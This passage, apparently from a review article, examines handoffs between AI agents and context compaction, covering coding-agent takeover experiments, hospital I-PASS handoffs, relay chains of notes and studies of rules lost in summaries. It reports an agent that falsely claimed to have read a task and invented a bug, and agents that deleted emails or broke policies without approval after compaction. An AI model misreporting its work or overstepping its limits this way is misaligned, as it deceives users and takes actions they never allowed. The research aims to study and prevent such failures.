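A version of this method that could drop any message failed in two ways. In one session, it dropped the description of the bug that the user wanted analysed. The agent claimed to have read the description, made up a different bug, spent about twenty steps looking for files that didn't exist, and submitted an unrelated edit. In another, it dropped the agent's record of its own repair, so when the agent found the new code in the file, it concluded that the bug had "already been fixed". Both agents could have recovered the missing information from their workspace, but they had no sign that anything was missing.

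### Measuring handoff debt

Handoff debt is the extra work a successor does to rediscover what its predecessor already knew. *Handoff Debt* measures it by interrupting coding agents partway through a task. The study used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source programs, with hidden tests that determine whether a repair works. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, started every task. KC and Budathoki interrupted it at up to three points per task: after its first edit to the program's code, after the first test or build result following an edit, and after the first edit following a failed result. All 75 tasks reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which made 181 interruptions.

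At each one, they froze the files and gave them to a successor along with the original task. They varied only what the successor learned about its predecessor's work, in four "views":

- **Repository only:** nothing beyond the files and the task.
- **Raw trace:** the predecessor's full log up to the interruption.
- **Summary notes:** a free-form account that Qwen wrote from the log.
- **Structured notes:** a note with fixed fields.

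Qwen, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B each took over after every interruption under every view, for a total of 2,172 runs. Their instructions were to treat the predecessor's account as historical notes and to verify important claims against the files.

The schema for the structured notes has 14 fields, half of which software fills in from the log and the files.

| Software fills in | A model fills in |
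|---|---|
| State of the changes to the repository | Understanding of the problem |
| Changed source files | Work completed |
| Other files produced | Evidence observed |
| Test outcome after the latest change | Failures and error messages |
| Latest test command | Remaining uncertainty |
| Evidence from that command | Notes on what may need undoing |
| Label for the state of the work, such as "needs completion" | Recommended next action |

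This division prevents some of the false entries that a schema alone would accept. A model can't misreport the last test result if software copies it from the log. Without a field for standing rules, the next agent learns of a rule only if it appears in the original task or the previous agent happens to mention it.

The table below shows the share of tasks each successor solved and the median number of "agent events" (the model's actions and the tool outputs it receives).

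| View | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Raw trace | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary notes | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Giving the successor any account of the earlier work reduced the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the median number of prompt tokens over the whole takeover by 42% to 63%. The raw trace made the first prompt twelve times as long (87,000 characters, compared with 7,200) but still reduced the median token total by at least half, because the successor reread the conversation at each step and needed fewer steps.

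The event percentages compare the medians of two groups of runs. When KC and Budathoki paired each run with the repository-only run from the same interruption, the reductions were smaller. Structured notes reduced events by between 24% and 34% for Qwen, compared with 44% using the medians, and by between 1% and 18% for Gemma, compared with 20%. The figures also leave out the work of writing the notes.

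The share of tasks solved rose by 1 to 15 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant for all three successors with the raw trace, but only for Devstral with notes. These results come from nine comparisons that were not corrected for multiple testing. With a strict correction, only Devstral's gains would remain significant.

A takeover could also count as solved without the successor repairing anything. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the files already contained a working repair, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Summary notes raised Devstral's total by 17 tasks, 13 from preserving a working repair and only 3 from finishing an incomplete one. Among the 110 interruptions with work left to do, no combination of model and view solved more than 28.2%.

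### Why failed attempts matter most

Successors with only the repository needed the most steps when they took over after a failed test and a further edit. The median at that point was 122 events for Qwen and 191 for Devstral, compared with 101 and 169 after a first edit. The raw trace also helped most at that point. It raised the share of solved tasks by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral, compared with 1.3 and 10.7 after a first edit.

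A likely reason is that the next agent can see a successful repair in the code even if the note omits it, while a failed attempt leaves either no trace, because the first agent undid it, or an edit with no explanation. Suppose the coder in the billing example makes the software wait longer before it resends a charge, finds that the double charge still appears, and removes the change. The next agent gets the original code and may well try a longer wait first.

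The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Qwen's 12.9 points amount to four tasks out of 31, and Gemma solved two fewer tasks with summary notes than with the repository alone. Tasks on which an agent has already failed a test are also probably harder than average. KC and Budathoki did not compare the notes with otherwise identical ones that left out the failed attempts, which would have tested this directly.

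### Why no format won for every successor

Over the whole takeover, Qwen processed fewer prompt tokens with summary notes than with the raw trace (602,000 versus 811,000), while Devstral processed more (2.3 million versus 1.66 million). A short account reduces token use if the successor can work well from it, but a successor that has to go back and investigate soon uses up the tokens saved.

The best format also depends on which detail matters most for the task. KC and Budathoki describe three cases with Qwen as the successor. In one, only the run with the raw trace succeeded, apparently because the exact history mattered. In another, only the run with structured notes succeeded, because they named the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial repair. In the third, the raw trace and the free summary both led to a solution, but the structured note left it unclear whether the tests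 had passed. Each format was tried only once per case, so chance may explain some of these differences. Successors also sometimes trusted a predecessor's mistaken interpretation despite being told to verify, and it took effort to separate useful evidence from dead ends in the raw trace.

The savings in effort are more robust. They persisted when Qwen repeated 40 of the takeovers three times under each view, and when Gemma and Devstral did the initial work. The raw trace reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings of predecessor and successor. But all three models are fairly small open-weight models working on code, where the files preserve much of the progress. An agent investigating a problem may have only read logs and left no files, in which case the note would matter more.

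None of the four views combined a short note with a log that the successor could search when needed, although this might give most of the benefit of both. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tries a different arrangement. One Claude model takes over a coding task from another, and in one condition the successor reads the full record and writes the summary itself. The successor may be better than its predecessor at selecting what it will need, but having it read the whole record once costs money.

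### Hospital handoffs and the read-back

Hospitals have the same problem at every shift change, when a doctor takes over patients they may never have met. Many use a handoff format called I-PASS. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists its five parts, which translate fairly directly to the billing example.

| Part of I-PASS | Equivalent in the billing example |
|---|---|
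| Illness severity | The software is still charging customers twice |
| Patient summary | The likely cause, the evidence for it and the causes ruled out |
| Action list | Force a slow answer on the test system |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If the double charge doesn't appear, stop and report back |
| Synthesis by receiver | The coder restates the note, and the investigator corrects any mistake |

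The last step is often called a read-back. It makes I-PASS a short conversation, whereas a note goes only one way.

Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (patient harm that better care would have avoided) fell by 30%. The trial compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other changes at the same time may have contributed. The doctors also received I-PASS as part of a wider programme, so the figures don't show the separate effect of the format or the read-back.

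Better handoffs don't always measurably improve outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of nine measures of handoff quality had improved, but they found no statistically significant difference in outcomes such as readmissions. It is also difficult to get staff to keep using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a hospital study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

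Compliance should be easier with agents, since software can reject an incomplete note. The contingency plan also seems well suited to agents, but the only place for one in the 14-field schema is the recommended next action. The read-back is harder to adopt because the first agent has often stopped running by the time its successor reads the note. Developers could keep the first agent available for one more exchange or, in a compaction, keep the history until the model has checked a restatement against it.

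A language model can also repeat a note accurately and still act on it wrongly, so a useful read-back would probably have to include the receiver's plan. If the coder replied "I will correct the eleven records, then change the retry code", the investigator could notice that its note had left out the ban on editing the production table. A read-back wouldn't help if the investigator was wrong about the cause, because the coder would repeat the mistake and the investigator would confirm it.

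Nobody seems to have directly tested read-back between AI agents. In one of the closest set-ups, from *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), the receiver checks each claim in a message against the facts of the problem rather than the sender's understanding. It checks the claims in its own earlier reasoning the same way, then answers from those that pass. This works only when the receiver has the facts, which the coder in the billing example lacks.

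*PCM* (2026), short for "proof-carrying messages", proposes that each message include signed log records for its claims and that the receiver mark every claim as proven, unproven or failed. If one agent asks another to refund $120, for example, the receiver can check the records before it pays. *PCM* warns that a record may prove less than it seems to. A person's approval of an action named "refund-81-approved" might only give permission to read a file.

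### Shared files and automatic checks

Agents need fewer messages if they can read the state of the work from shared files and have software check it. Anthropic used this approach when its agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each theorem to the smaller theorems it depends on. Any agent could split a theorem into parts, and the others could look up which parts were ready to prove. Dozens of agents finished the formalization in 11 days, with about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of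 code.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run, in which a lead agent and 999 helpers worked without Prove2Me or a researcher's directions. The lead divided up the work, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. Each helper worked on its own copy of the code, checked its proof with Lean and submitted it to a shared version, where a grader checked it again. The team took 28.7 hours and generated a third as many tokens as the first run. It used a newer model and had 47 results already proved in the first run, so the improvement doesn't show that a database is better than Prove2Me's graph.

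Once Lean has accepted a proof, an agent that wants to use the theorem needs only its statement. It doesn't need most of what a handoff note would normally contain, such as how the proof works, which approaches failed, who wrote it or how confident they were.

Agents working on an unproved theorem still need to communicate, because Lean doesn't flag a false statement they are trying to prove. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, which caught several false statements early. Agents also corrected one another's plans. For example, after one agent estimated that a result would take days, another noticed that it depended on a theorem that the project expected to take months to prove.

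Even formal statements can drift from their intended meaning as many agents edit them. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) lists this drift among the main problems of long proofs, along with local repairs that damage distant work. Its system keeps the plan, proof outline and progress record in a single Lean file, which a dedicated agent audits.

The checker has to be reliable too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a very short bogus proof of the theorem pass. Anthropic's proof had also passed two independent checkers.

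Shared files are less useful when nobody can check the work automatically. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft trying to build "a thriving civilization". They had shared files and sent one another about 5,900 messages. They set up permits, written rules and a ledger for rations, but spent the run in crowded shelters, short of food. Minecraft differs from mathematics in many other ways, so the lack of automatic checking may not have been the main problem.

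Most software projects fall between the two because they have test suites, which check examples of what a program should do. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that in early 2026, 16 Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, over nearly 2,000 sessions in a shared codebase. Anthropic's *Long running Claude* recommends this way of working for tasks with a clear scope and clear success criteria.

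In the billing example, the investigator could write a test that forces a slow answer and counts the charges. The coder could then run it to see the fault, and the reviewer could run it to check the repair, without relying on anyone's description. The two unexplained charges would still have to go in a note, since nobody knows yet what a test for them should do. The note would also have to include the ban on changing the production table, because the test would pass whether or not the coder had edited customers' records. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* suggests that the ban could weaken as agents pass it on.

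## Summaries written from earlier summaries

A note often passes through several agents. The coder in the billing example bases its note to the reviewer partly on its own work and partly on the investigator's note. An agent that compacts its context for the third time usually summarizes a window that begins with its second summary. A detail missing from one note will also be missing from the later ones, unless an agent rediscovers it.

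### Retelling and iterated learning

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied chains like this by having people pass a memory from one to the next. According to Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, the retold versions took on features of the tellers' own culture.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a related result about iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what the previous learner produced, forms a hypothesis about what lies behind it, and produces something for the next. The learners in their model start with a prior, which is the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and they update it correctly. Each then picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its updated probability. In the long run, the chance that a learner holds a hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability,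 whatever the first learner saw, and more informative messages only slow the drift toward the prior.

Suppose that, before reading anything, agents see an 80% chance that the retry code caused a double charge and a 20% chance that overlapping billing runs did. The true cause is overlapping runs, and the first agent knows it. Each agent passes on a single clue, which has a 90% chance of pointing to the cause that agent believes. The second agent then has a 37% chance of blaming the retry code, the third 57% and the sixth 77%. In the long run the chance levels off at 80%, which is the rate of switching to the retry code divided by the sum of the switching rates in both directions, or 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094).

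The result depends on how the agents choose a cause. If every agent chose the most probable cause, each would believe a clue this reliable, and the chain would settle on each cause half the time. If the clue were right only 70% of the time, every agent after the first would blame the retry code regardless of the clue. The theory also leaves out the new evidence that working agents collect, which can correct errors in the chain.

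Text can drift even when language models are only asked to retell it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, with instructions to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from each text. Texts that started out different tended to converge in properties such as toxicity and length, and they converged more strongly under open-ended instructions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used chains of translations, found more distortion in longer chains. Neither study tested whether a reader could still act on the final text.

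### Eight agents and a 300-character note

Liu tested this with the text games described earlier. In one of them, the player has to work out how a screen with two dials, two buttons and four lamps operates. The state of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) indicates how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match the lamps and the player has made one other move first.

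Each round of a game has a new starting situation, and repeating the moves that won one round wins another at most 5% of the time. A note therefore helps only if it contains something that holds in every round. The games use made-up words, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Liu compared six conditions:

| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of the next note can read |
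|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Relay | The previous player's note | That note and the writer's own round |
| Compaction relay | The previous player's note | The same, plus the record of every earlier round |
| Record relay | The record of every earlier round | No note |
| Memory | Its own full history, because one agent plays all eight rounds | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | No note |

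Agents' notes could have at most 300 characters. The four eight-round conditions used the same starting situations in the same order. Liu averaged the 0-to-5 scores from the last four rounds. Handoff loss is the Memory score minus the Relay score.

| Model | Relay | Memory | Handoff loss | Share of learning lost | Rounds one agent needed to match the chain's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 19% | 4.0 |
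| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 0.64 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 0.67 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 0.59 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 0.26 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 games) | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.43 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share of learning lost is the handoff loss divided by a single agent's gain from its history (its Memory score minus its Solo score). All six losses are statistically distinguishable from zero. With the designer's note, every model scored at least 4.6, so all of them could play well once they knew the rules. The chains also learned, but at most about half as fast as a single agent.

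### Splitting the handoff loss

A relay differs from a single agent in that the agent changes, the history shrinks to 300 characters, and each note builds on the last. The other conditions separate these effects. If M, F, C and R are the scores for Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The equation holds for any four numbers, since F and C cancel. It is useful here because each bracket compares two conditions that differ in one respect. M − F is the loss from changing the agent, F − C is the loss from compressing the record once, and C − R is the added loss from writing notes from notes. For each of three models, Liu ran all four conditions on the ten games where that model had lost most.

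| Model | Handoff loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Letting the writer read the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra, 70% for Sol and 40% for Terra, without lengthening the note. Terra lost slightly more from a single compression than from repeated ones, apparently because it was worse at summarizing a full record.

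These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Liu picked the games by their measured loss, with only three chains per game, so some were probably included because their chains were unlucky. New chains would tend to do better on those games even without the record. Across all 56 games, which avoids this selection problem, access to the record recovered 0.39 of Sol's 0.64 points, or about 61%. The uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64 points), but the effect is clearly above zero.

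### What the notes contained

Liu also graded the notes fact by fact. After the first round, Sol's relay notes correctly included 30% of a game's facts. The share rose to 50% by the fifth round and then stopped rising, although the designer had fitted every fact into the same space.

A correct fact in one of Sol's notes was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. These two rates almost explain the plateau. By the formula from the example of the two causes, a chain that loses 11% of its correct facts at each handoff and gains 14% of the missing ones levels off at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. Liu concludes that chains preserve conclusions well but are poor at reaching them. Even so, at an 11% loss per handoff, a fact has only a 44% chance of surviving seven handoffs in a row.

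Access to the record made the notes more complete. The share of facts stated correctly in Sol's late notes rose from 24% to 47% on 12 games that included its ten worst. Astra's share rose from 40% to 54% on nine games.

Sol's late notes had only 6% of the facts wrong, and most of the remaining failures were omissions, although iterated learning might suggest that the notes would be full of the agents' own assumptions. False claims were more common on the ten worst games, making up 18% of the claims in Sol's notes. Another 16% were true general rules, and 65% were descriptions of events in a single round, which were of little use to a player in a new situation.

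### Why longer notes helped and instructions did not

With the ordinary request for a note, Sol scored 1.65 on its ten worst games. Liu tried to improve this score by changing the request or the length limit.

| What the writer had to do | Limit in characters | Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Write an ordinary note | 300 | 1.65 |
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 | 1.57 |
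| Write an ordinary note | 600 | 2.48 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 600 | 1.95 |
| Write an ordinary note | 1,500 | 3.83 |
| Mark what is verified and record what is unexplained | 1,500 | 3.49 |
| Write an ordinary note, with access to the full record | 300 | 3.47 |

None of the special instructions made much difference, and most scores were slightly lower than with the ordinary request. An instruction can't give the writer observations from rounds it never saw. A longer note can carry some of those observations forward, even if nobody understands them yet, and a later agent can compare them with its own. That would also explain why a limit of 1,500 characters brought no improvement when the writer already had the record. Increasing the limit for ordinary notes to 3,000 characters didn't help either.

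The poor result for recording unexplained observations seems to conflict with the better of the two billing notes, which lists two charges that the investigator can't explain. The difference may be that the investigator has a nearly complete diagnosis, so the exceptions stand out, while a player who has barely started to understand a game can't explain most of what it sees and can't tell which parts will matter.

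### Why stronger models lose on harder games

Sol solved 13 of the games within two rounds when it played with its full history, and the relay lost only 0.03 points on these. The loss was 0.62 points on the 20 games that Sol solved in the third or fourth round, and 1.01 on the other 23. If one round is enough to reveal a rule, the agent only has to write it down, but if the rule takes several rounds, each agent in a relay may see a different piece of evidence and discard it.

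The same could happen in the billing example. Suppose three investigators work in turn, and each finds one double charge that didn't follow a slow answer. Each leaves it out of its summary as noise. If all three charges were in a foreign currency, only an agent with all the logs could notice the pattern.

A game can also be too hard for a model to learn even with its full history, so the model has little knowledge to lose. The four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 points on the games about machines, such as the one with the dials, because they hardly learned them in any condition. Sol lost 2.23 points on these games and Astra lost 1.20. The weaker models lost most on games that were easy for the two strongest. As models improve, the loss should therefore move to harder problems, at least if those problems take more than one agent's turn to understand.

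### People lost less

Liu based the design on *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), in which 80 people played ten simple video games in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives in each game and then left a message for the next player. The first players completed almost 20 levels in total, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives.

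The study also reports a correlation of 0.87 between the learning curves of chains and individuals across games. This shows that the same games were hard for both, but the correlation could have been the same if chains had always done a little worse than individuals.

The people had several advantages over the models. They replayed the same levels, so a message could include a route as well as rules. Their messages weren't limited to 300 characters and grew from a median of two sentences to six. They could edit the message they had received, though Sol gained little from being asked to do the same. They also earned a bonus if the next player did well. *Language and Experience* (2025) found that advice from earlier players cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25, so a single human message can be useful. Nobody has tested whether people would also lose less than models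 on Liu's games, which they could play through a graphical interface.

### Keeping the record in real work

Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The evidence comes from small artificial games played by six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The three models tested on writing from the record are all OpenAI's, and the code is not public. The 300-character limit is also far below the 1,000 to 2,000 tokens that Anthropic describes for a subagent's report. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters removed most of the loss, but a real report may have to cover far more than the games' eight short rounds.

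Other experiments also find that repeated rewriting does damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles. When it wrote the lessons in one pass, it solved all 19 puzzles. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its success rate fell from 100% to 52.6% by the tenth time through the set. The starting rate is inflated because the study chose puzzles that the model had already solved without lessons. In ten repeated runs on a larger set, the average success rate fell from 58.5% without lessons to 38.5% with them.

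The same study also varied what the model could do at each update and tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds.

| How the model kept its lessons | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrote them in place | 43.2% |
| Only added to them, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted, without editing | 64.0% |
| Only added, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

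Hiding the earlier lessons improved results by 20 percentage points, so an old summary can evidently mislead the writer of the next one. In Liu's Compaction relay, the writer saw both the record and the previous note, and might have done better with the record alone.

A single rewrite can also discard most of the text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose accumulated advice shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step. Its accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no advice. The paper's remedy is to store advice as separate items and have ordinary software merge in new ones, so that the model never rewrites the whole text.

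An agent that keeps the original record can still fail to find what it needs there. In a small test by Colaco and Lahjouji, a model that repeatedly overwrote its summary recalled 33% to 56% of twelve facts, compared with about 95% when it could retrieve the original text. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 50 simulated sessions in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. Agents that kept rewriting their memories as a summary lost 22% to 88% of the facts, depending on the model. Agents that used a simple search over the raw text lost none, but their accuracy still fell by 29 to 37 percentage points as similar entries accumulated and the search returned the wrong ones.

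Reading the whole history worked better for recent models. With all of it in context, about 122,000 tokens, GPT-6 Luna answered 94% of the questions about facts correctly after the last session, while the much older GPT-4o-mini answered 8% correctly. Luna also lost only 9% of the facts when it managed its own notes, but users had stated these facts outright, so it didn't have to infer anything before writing them down.

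Once the record is too long for the context window, an agent can't reread all of it. A developer could instead have the agent summarize each stretch of work once, from the log of that stretch, and leave the summary unchanged. This resembles the puzzle experiment's add-only method with the earlier lessons hidden, which came closest to the raw records. The summaries would still miss patterns that span several stretches, such as the three foreign-currency charges, unless an agent went back to the logs. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) makes that easier by linking each stored lesson to the run it came from, so that an agent can recover missing details and reconsider the advice.

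## What summaries drop: facts, rules and warnings

A single summary can do a lot of damage even if no agent rewrites it. Most exact values disappear, and rules about how to do a task are more likely to disappear than the task itself. A warning can stay in the text but no longer stop anyone from acting.

### Exact values

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested models on made-up pharmacology records, each giving the strength of one drug's effect on one target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about a specific value correctly, even when 7,000 records nearly filled its context window. After a summary replaced the records, four models did far worse, even when the summary was half as long as the original.

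| Compression | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 to 1 | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 to 1 | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 to 1 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 to 1 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Each figure seems to be based on about 20 questions, so chance may explain why GPT-5.4 did better at 5 to 1 than at 2 to 1.

The paper's headline result shows a smaller loss. After Sonnet 4.5 reduced 2,000 records to about 3,000 characters, it still answered 8 of 20 questions (40%) correctly. That rate can't hold for the whole set, because 40% of the records would be 800, and the summary had fewer than four characters for each of those. The result also conflicts with the table, where the same model scored zero after much less compression. Reassuringly, for the other 12 questions, the model reported that the information was missing and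 never made up a number.

A summary can protect a few exact values by copying them. A summary prompt in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has a section for exact identifiers and an instruction to preserve IDs, file paths and dates unchanged. In the billing example, this would work for the IDs of the eleven double charges but not for thousands of records.

For larger collections, Zahn and Chana keep each fact outside the context window as a separate object with a subject, a relation, a value and a note of its source. Software turns the subject and relation into a key. When a question arrives, a small model picks out its subject and relation, the software looks up the key, and a larger model answers from the one fact retrieved. For the billing fault, the subject could be the ID of a charge and the relation the payment provider's response time.

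This method answered every direct question correctly with up to 10,000 facts in the store, as expected, since the facts were stored uncompressed. Accuracy fell to 80% when questions used unusual wording, because the resulting key sometimes didn't match the stored one. On 19 questions that required combining two facts, the model answered 15 correctly using the store and 6 with all 500 facts in its context. Ordinary search by similarity of meaning also worked at every store size, but on a separate set of nearly identical documents it ranked the right one first only 20% of the time.

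A fact store helps only if the agent looks up the right facts. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't require the agent to write a query. The system stores the internal data a model builds up as it reads, then retrieves the parts that best match what the agent is doing now. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 43.8% with ordinary compaction to 48.4%.

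### Rules about how to work

A side constraint is a standing instruction about how an agent may do a task, such as "ask before deleting". If a summary omits the instruction, the agent can still pursue the goal, but nothing in its context rules out the forbidden methods.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on an incident from February 2026. Meta's director of AI alignment had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails without confirming, apparently after compaction. In the experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to review 460 emails and suggest which to delete. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to". Software compacted the agent's context when it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve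 any deletions.

No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. They did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%). The 100 sessions continued from only 20 compacted runs, each with five wordings of "continue", so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate runs would be.

Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent wrote something resembling an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

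Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules, one at a time, into the first user message of long histories of chats, tool use or research sessions. A second model then judged whether the compacted text still contained the rule. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

That average includes two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, and both lost nearly every rule. Without them, the average is about 23%. Results also varied widely. With a summary prompt that has a section for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research sessions but only 6.7% in chats. Each chat history was assembled from many separate conversations, so a rule from the first conversation could easily have looked out of date.

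### Effective retention

A model may happen to obey a rule that its summary lacks, or ignore one that it has. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave the model a choice between two responses, only one of which followed the rule. A model that has never seen the rule still picks the right response about half the time, which makes a poor summary look better than it is. Effective retention corrects for this:

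ER = (C − B) / (U − B)

Effective retention is (C − B)/(U − B), where C is the share of right choices after compaction, B is the share when the model has the full history without the rule, and U is the share when the rule appears immediately after the summary. A value of 0 means that the model behaves as if the user had never stated the rule, and 1 means that it behaves as if the user had just stated it. When gpt-oss-120b summarized records of tool use with a general prompt, C was 58.5%, B was 46.1% and U was 98.3%, which gives an effective retention of 12.4/52.2, or about 0.24.

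Compaction accounts for only part of the shortfall. Even with the full history, which included the rule 100,000 tokens earlier, the model chose correctly only 65.1% of the time, which would be 0.36 on the same scale. Compaction made a bigger difference in a test of six of the rules where the model could write its own reply or call a tool. The model complied 73.4% of the time with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 27.8% when the history had never contained the rule.

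A rule's position in the history also affects whether it survives. In the records of tool use, gpt-oss-120b with the constraints-section prompt kept 36% of the rules from the start of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. With the general prompt, introducing a rule as "an important constraint" raised its chance of surviving from 9% to 22%. Rules about process, such as searching the web before every answer, survived least often overall. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems.

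### Whether a missing rule causes the violation

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence of cause and effect. Seven models worked through nine short scenarios, each with a policy near the start and, at the end, a request that would break it. In one, the policy forbids email to anyone outside the company, and the user later asks the agent to email an external lawyer. No model broke a policy when it had the full history. After compaction replaced the history with a summary, the models broke the policy in 30% of trials. When there had never been a policy, they did what it would have forbidden in 47%. The summaries were deliberately very short, which probably made the loss worse than usual.

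Chen then edited the summaries by hand. The model GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60% of trials when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. Chen also had models act on one another's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the policy 7% of the time with its own summary and 53% of the time with one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent that usually follows a policy when working from its own summaries can therefore break it often when another model writes them.

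Compaction affected company-specific policies most, raising violations by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The ban in the billing example is probably closer to a company-specific policy, since correcting customers' records is ordinary work that happens to need approval.

Some rules are worded as facts. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, give the example "Patient is allergic to penicillin". The sentence contains no "must" or "never", but an agent that loses it may recommend amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. Their system uses a model to judge whether removing each line of an agent's stored knowledge could make some action unsafe. It keeps the lines that could word for word and shortens or drops less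 important ones. If the protected lines alone don't fit, it flags the result as unsafe.

Sorting lines this way also helps when an agent compacts its context repeatedly. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Claude Code's usual compaction prompt, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% after five. Their own system kept 96% over five rounds. In a smaller test by Zahn and Chana, 91% of 20 project rules survived the first round and 46% survived the third. Twenty rules take up much less space than thousands of drug records, which may explain why so many survived the first round. In the later rounds, the model didn't report a gap but went back to common defaults, such as three retries when the project had settled on seven, so these losses were harder to notice than missing facts.

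### Keeping rules apart from the summary

Wang and colleagues expanded the general prompt to tell the summarizing model to preserve the user's rules. On the chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

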